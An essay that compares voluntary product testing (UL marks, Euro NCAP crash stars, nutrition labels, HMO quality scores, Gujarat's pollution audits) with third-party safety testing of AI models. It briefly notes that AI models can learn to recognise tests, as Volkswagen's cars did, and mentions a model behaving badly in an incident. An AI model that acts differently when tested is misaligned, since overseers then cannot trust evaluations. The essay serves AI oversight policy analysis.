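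In the early years, UL's mark was probably a good costly signal, because a dishonest maker would have had to build a working extinguisher to get it. Once nearly every maker had the mark, buyers could no longer use it to tell which ones cared most about safety, but it still kept the worst goods off the shelves because products had to pass UL's tests to get it. CAISI's agreements are nearly as widespread among leading American developers, but they don't provide the same protection, because a developer can sign one without passing any tests.

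### The fourth star

Until 1997, European carmakers had to pass only basic legal crash tests, and nobody published the results. The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) lists the founders of Euro NCAP, a new testing programme, as three governments, the AA itself (a British motoring organisation) and the FIA (an international motoring federation). The programme crashed popular cars and gave each up to four stars for how well it protected its occupants.

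Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, on 4 February 1997. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars, four others got two, and the Rover 100 got one. Roger King, the British industry's spokesman, said that the testers had designed the tests "on purpose so that cars fail them", according to The Independent's *Nice car*. Rover complained that the tests were more severe than the law required, which was deliberate. According to SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, a car that merely meets the legal requirements now gets no stars.

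Leading carmakers also said no car could get four stars. Five months later the Volvo S40 did, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017). It was the only one of 13 family cars to do so. The table compares its frontal crash results with the Rover's, using Euro NCAP's reports on the Rover (1997) and the Volvo (1997).

| | Rover 100 | Volvo S40 |
|---|---|---|
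| Stars | 1 | 4 |
| Windscreen pillar moved back | 488 mm | 48 mm |
| Steering wheel moved back | 312 mm | 59 mm |
| Driver's door after the crash | Opened only with tools | Opened by hand |
| Weight of car | 815 kg | 1,231 kg |

Volvo can't have designed a car in five months, so it had evidently done most of the work before star ratings began. The test revealed an existing difference between makers. The comparison makes Volvo look slightly better than it should, because the S40 was a bigger and newer car, and no small car got the top rating, by then five stars, until the Renault Modus in November 2004. But the S40 was already on the road when it got four stars, which the industry had said no car could do.

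The Rover 100 is the standard example of a bad score ending a product. Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* (2017) says that its sales "tanked" and that Rover withdrew it six months after the results, but Honest John's *Rover 100 ends* (1997) dates the last car to 23 December, more than ten months after them. The car also had other problems. Its basic design dated from 1980, and The Independent's *Rover supermini crashes to bottom of car survey* reports that a magazine survey had called it "old and sad in every way". The four cars with two stars stayed on sale. Euro NCAP thought a little improvement would have given the Rover two stars as well, so Rover may have decided that such an old car wasn't worth fixing.

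### Testing without permission

Carmakers had opposed European funding for Euro NCAP, but once it was funded they couldn't keep their cars out of it, because its testers bought two of each model. Buyers therefore learned a great deal from how a car performed, but nothing from its maker's willingness to take part.

Outside testers can do something similar with an AI model after its release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and peralice did with Claude Fable 5.2. But nobody can buy an unreleased model, and developers don't normally sell copies with the safeguards off. Even after launch, a developer can close a tester's account or change the model, whereas Rover couldn't alter a car that the testers already owned.

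Testing after release also works better for cars than for AI models. An unsafe car injures people one crash at a time over many years, so a rating that comes out after launch still helps most buyers. An AI model that could help someone attack a power grid might do its worst damage in the first week after release.

### Do crash ratings predict real injuries?

Star ratings are useful only if cars that do well in the laboratory also do well on the road. According to the European Commission, when cars collide with each other, those with three or four stars are about 30% safer than those with two stars or no rating. This figure comes from real crashes, though some of the gap may arise because the higher-rated cars were newer or heavier. The Commission also cites an American finding that the risk of life-threatening injury fell by about a third after the United States began rating cars. That evidence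 is weaker because it comes from crash tests, so it mainly shows that test results improved.

Euro NCAP's best-known figure, 78,000 lives saved, is an estimate of all car occupant deaths prevented between 1998 and 2015. Europe also made tougher crash tests compulsory from October 1998, over strong industry opposition, as Ward (2018) describes in *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*. Because the ratings and laws were introduced at almost the same time, the lives saved can't all be attributed to either one.

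Carmakers design for the tests. *A Survey on Modelling of Automotive Radar Sensors* describes engineers running Euro NCAP's procedures in simulation while a car is still a concept. Designing for the tests helps drivers as long as the tests resemble real crashes. Euro NCAP typically tightens them every two years.

Carmakers improved much less where the benefit went to people other than the buyer. Euro NCAP also measured how badly a car would hurt a pedestrian and made those results just as public, but the Commission called the industry's response "very poor". At the time, only one car had ever got four stars for protecting pedestrians, and fewer than 7% had got three. The simpler explanation is that people choosing a car think about crashes in which they are inside it, although pedestrian protection may be a harder engineering problem, and *Real-world car-to-pedestrian-crash data from an urban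 centre* calls it unclear how well laboratory results match real accidents. If buyers' priorities are the reason, the result is discouraging for AI, because the people a hacker or a home-made virus would hurt are mostly not the developer's customers.

A maker can also cheat on a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce their pollution during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the gap by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to, and outside testers can't do an equivalent check of a model in ordinary use, because the developer holds the records of how it behaves with customers.

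### What companies hide when they can

Carmakers couldn't stop Euro NCAP from publishing. Sellers who control their own information behave differently, and two studies measured how.

Until the 1990s, American food companies could decide whether to put nutrition labels on most products. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared the labels and supermarket sales of salad dressings before and after a law made labels compulsory. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones didn't. The theory of unravelling predicts that the best products will be labelled, but it also predicts that labelling will spread to all but the worst, which didn't happen. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat, and shoppers couldn't tell a moderately fatty one from the worst. Once labels were compulsory, sales of the fattest dressings fell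 significantly.

Printing a label is cheap, so the cost of disclosure can't explain much of that silence. Shoppers probably didn't think hard about why a bottle had no label. Someone who reads a system card with no outside test results might not wonder why they are missing, either.

The other study, *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO’s Subsequent Public Disclosure*, followed American health plans, which could choose each year whether to publish their quality-of-care scores. McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues (2002) ranked plans on nine measures, such as how many children got their vaccinations, and checked which plans were still publishing a year later.

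| | Scores published in 1997 | Scores published in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that published | 329 | 292 |
| Stopped the next year | 161 (49%) | 67 (23%) |
| Odds of stopping, worst third compared with best third | 3.6 times as high | 5.7 times as high |

HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002) reported the odds ratio of 3.6 as meaning that low scorers were between three and four times more likely to stop. That overstates the difference, because odds aren't probabilities. If 35% of the best plans had stopped, odds 3.6 times as high would mean that about 66% of the worst did, which is still a large difference but slightly less than double.

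The expense of collecting the data can't have been the main reason plans stopped publishing their scores, because just over half of those that stopped still sent their scores privately to the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which ran the scheme. McCormick and colleagues couldn't see the plans' scores after they stopped publishing, so they had to judge the plans by their scores from the year before.

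The committee replied that the data were out of date. Since 1999 it had required plans to publish their scores if they wanted its accreditation, which helps them attract customers, and in 2001–2002 only five plans declined. That number comes from the committee's spokesman, but it fits the theory, because plans now had more to lose by not publishing. A smaller penalty may not be enough to make everyone report. American hospices lose money if they fail to report quality data, yet *In Search of Hospice Information* cites research in which those that didn't report had lower nurse staffing.

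Companies also get better with experience at choosing when to have their results counted. Large American medical practices could choose whether patients' ratings counted towards their official quality score. In *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices*, 79% of the practices with the best ratings and 66% of those with the worst initially chose to count them. Two years later the figures were 96% and 68%.

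Outsiders can apply the health-plan test to AI by watching what a developer does after a bad result. Anthropic and OpenAI do fairly well on this test. AISI published embarrassing findings about both companies' models in August 2026 and has since tested newer models from each. But withdrawing from testing would have attracted far more attention than a health plan's withdrawal did.

### When the company pays the tester

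The best evidence on paid testers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The written rules were sensible. Auditors had to requalify every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

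*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the rules weren't working. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping the measurements.

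The researchers and the state's pollution regulator then ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They kept 240 under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

- The organisers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

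False passes fell by 80%, from 29% of readings to about 6%. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a modest fall compared with the usual differences between factories), and the dirtiest ones cut the most. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference must have come from how they got their work and pay, not from their character.

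The experiment introduced all the changes together, so nobody knows which mattered most. The regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, which no AI tester can do to a developer. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

UL is a counterexample, because it is also paid by the companies whose products it tests and has kept its reputation for over a century. This may be because insurers relied on UL's mark and lost money when approved goods caught fire, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who invented a reading harmed only the factory's neighbours. For a long time UL also had few serious rivals, so a maker with a bad product couldn't easily find a more lenient laboratory. For AI testers too, the developer's freedom to replace them may therefore matter more than who pays them.

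### Does AI meet the conditions?

Voluntary testing separated good makers from bad ones when four conditions held. AI meets each of them only in part.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Euro NCAP crashed every car in the same way | Before 1997, buyers couldn't compare makers' own tests | AISI gave eight models the same challenges, but they came from only two developers |
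| Published grades | Every car that Euro NCAP tested got its stars in public | Health plans could withdraw | Developers write their own system cards, and CAISI says little about unreleased American models |
| Buyers who care | Drivers wanted to survive a crash | Pedestrians weren't the ones buying the car | Many of the people at risk aren't customers |
| Testers whom makers can't pick or drop | Euro NCAP bought the cars, and Gujarat's new system assigned auditors | Gujarat's factories had hired their own | Developers choose their private testers, and AISI needs their consent |

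Shared tests go out of date much faster for AI than for cars. Euro NCAP can wait two years between updates because cars change slowly. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows about a hundredfold in two years, so a test that was hard at first would be far too easy by the next update.

Published grades would be the easiest condition to meet. Testers could publish a simple grade for each model on, for example, how easily a criminal can get past its safeguards, without revealing their methods. The Future of Life Institute's grades depend mainly on what companies disclose, while Euro NCAP's engineers measured crash damage themselves.

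Large customers could do some of what insurers and shops did for UL. A bank or hospital chain that refused to buy untested models would give developers a commercial reason to accept tests, at least for dangers that threaten the customer. Insurers could help with ordinary hacking losses but would be less useful against a catastrophe too big for them to cover.

A system modeled on Gujarat's reform could stop developers from picking their testers. Developers would pay into a common fund, an independent body would randomly assign a qualified tester to each new model, and another tester would repeat some of the work. But there are so few experienced testers that the body would have little to choose from, and Apollo can't replace SecureBio on a question about viruses. Repeating the work would also give more people access to each unreleased model, which raises the risk of a leak.

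The comparison fails most seriously on whether the tests can be checked against real events. Researchers could compare Euro NCAP's stars with injuries in real collisions because there were many collisions to study. No AI-assisted epidemic has happened, so nobody can say how well a biology test would predict one. Smaller accidents offer a partial check. When AISI built simulated challenges after its July incident, Claude Mythos 5 behaved much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, just as it had on the live internet. But AISI already knew about the incident when it designed those challenges, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.
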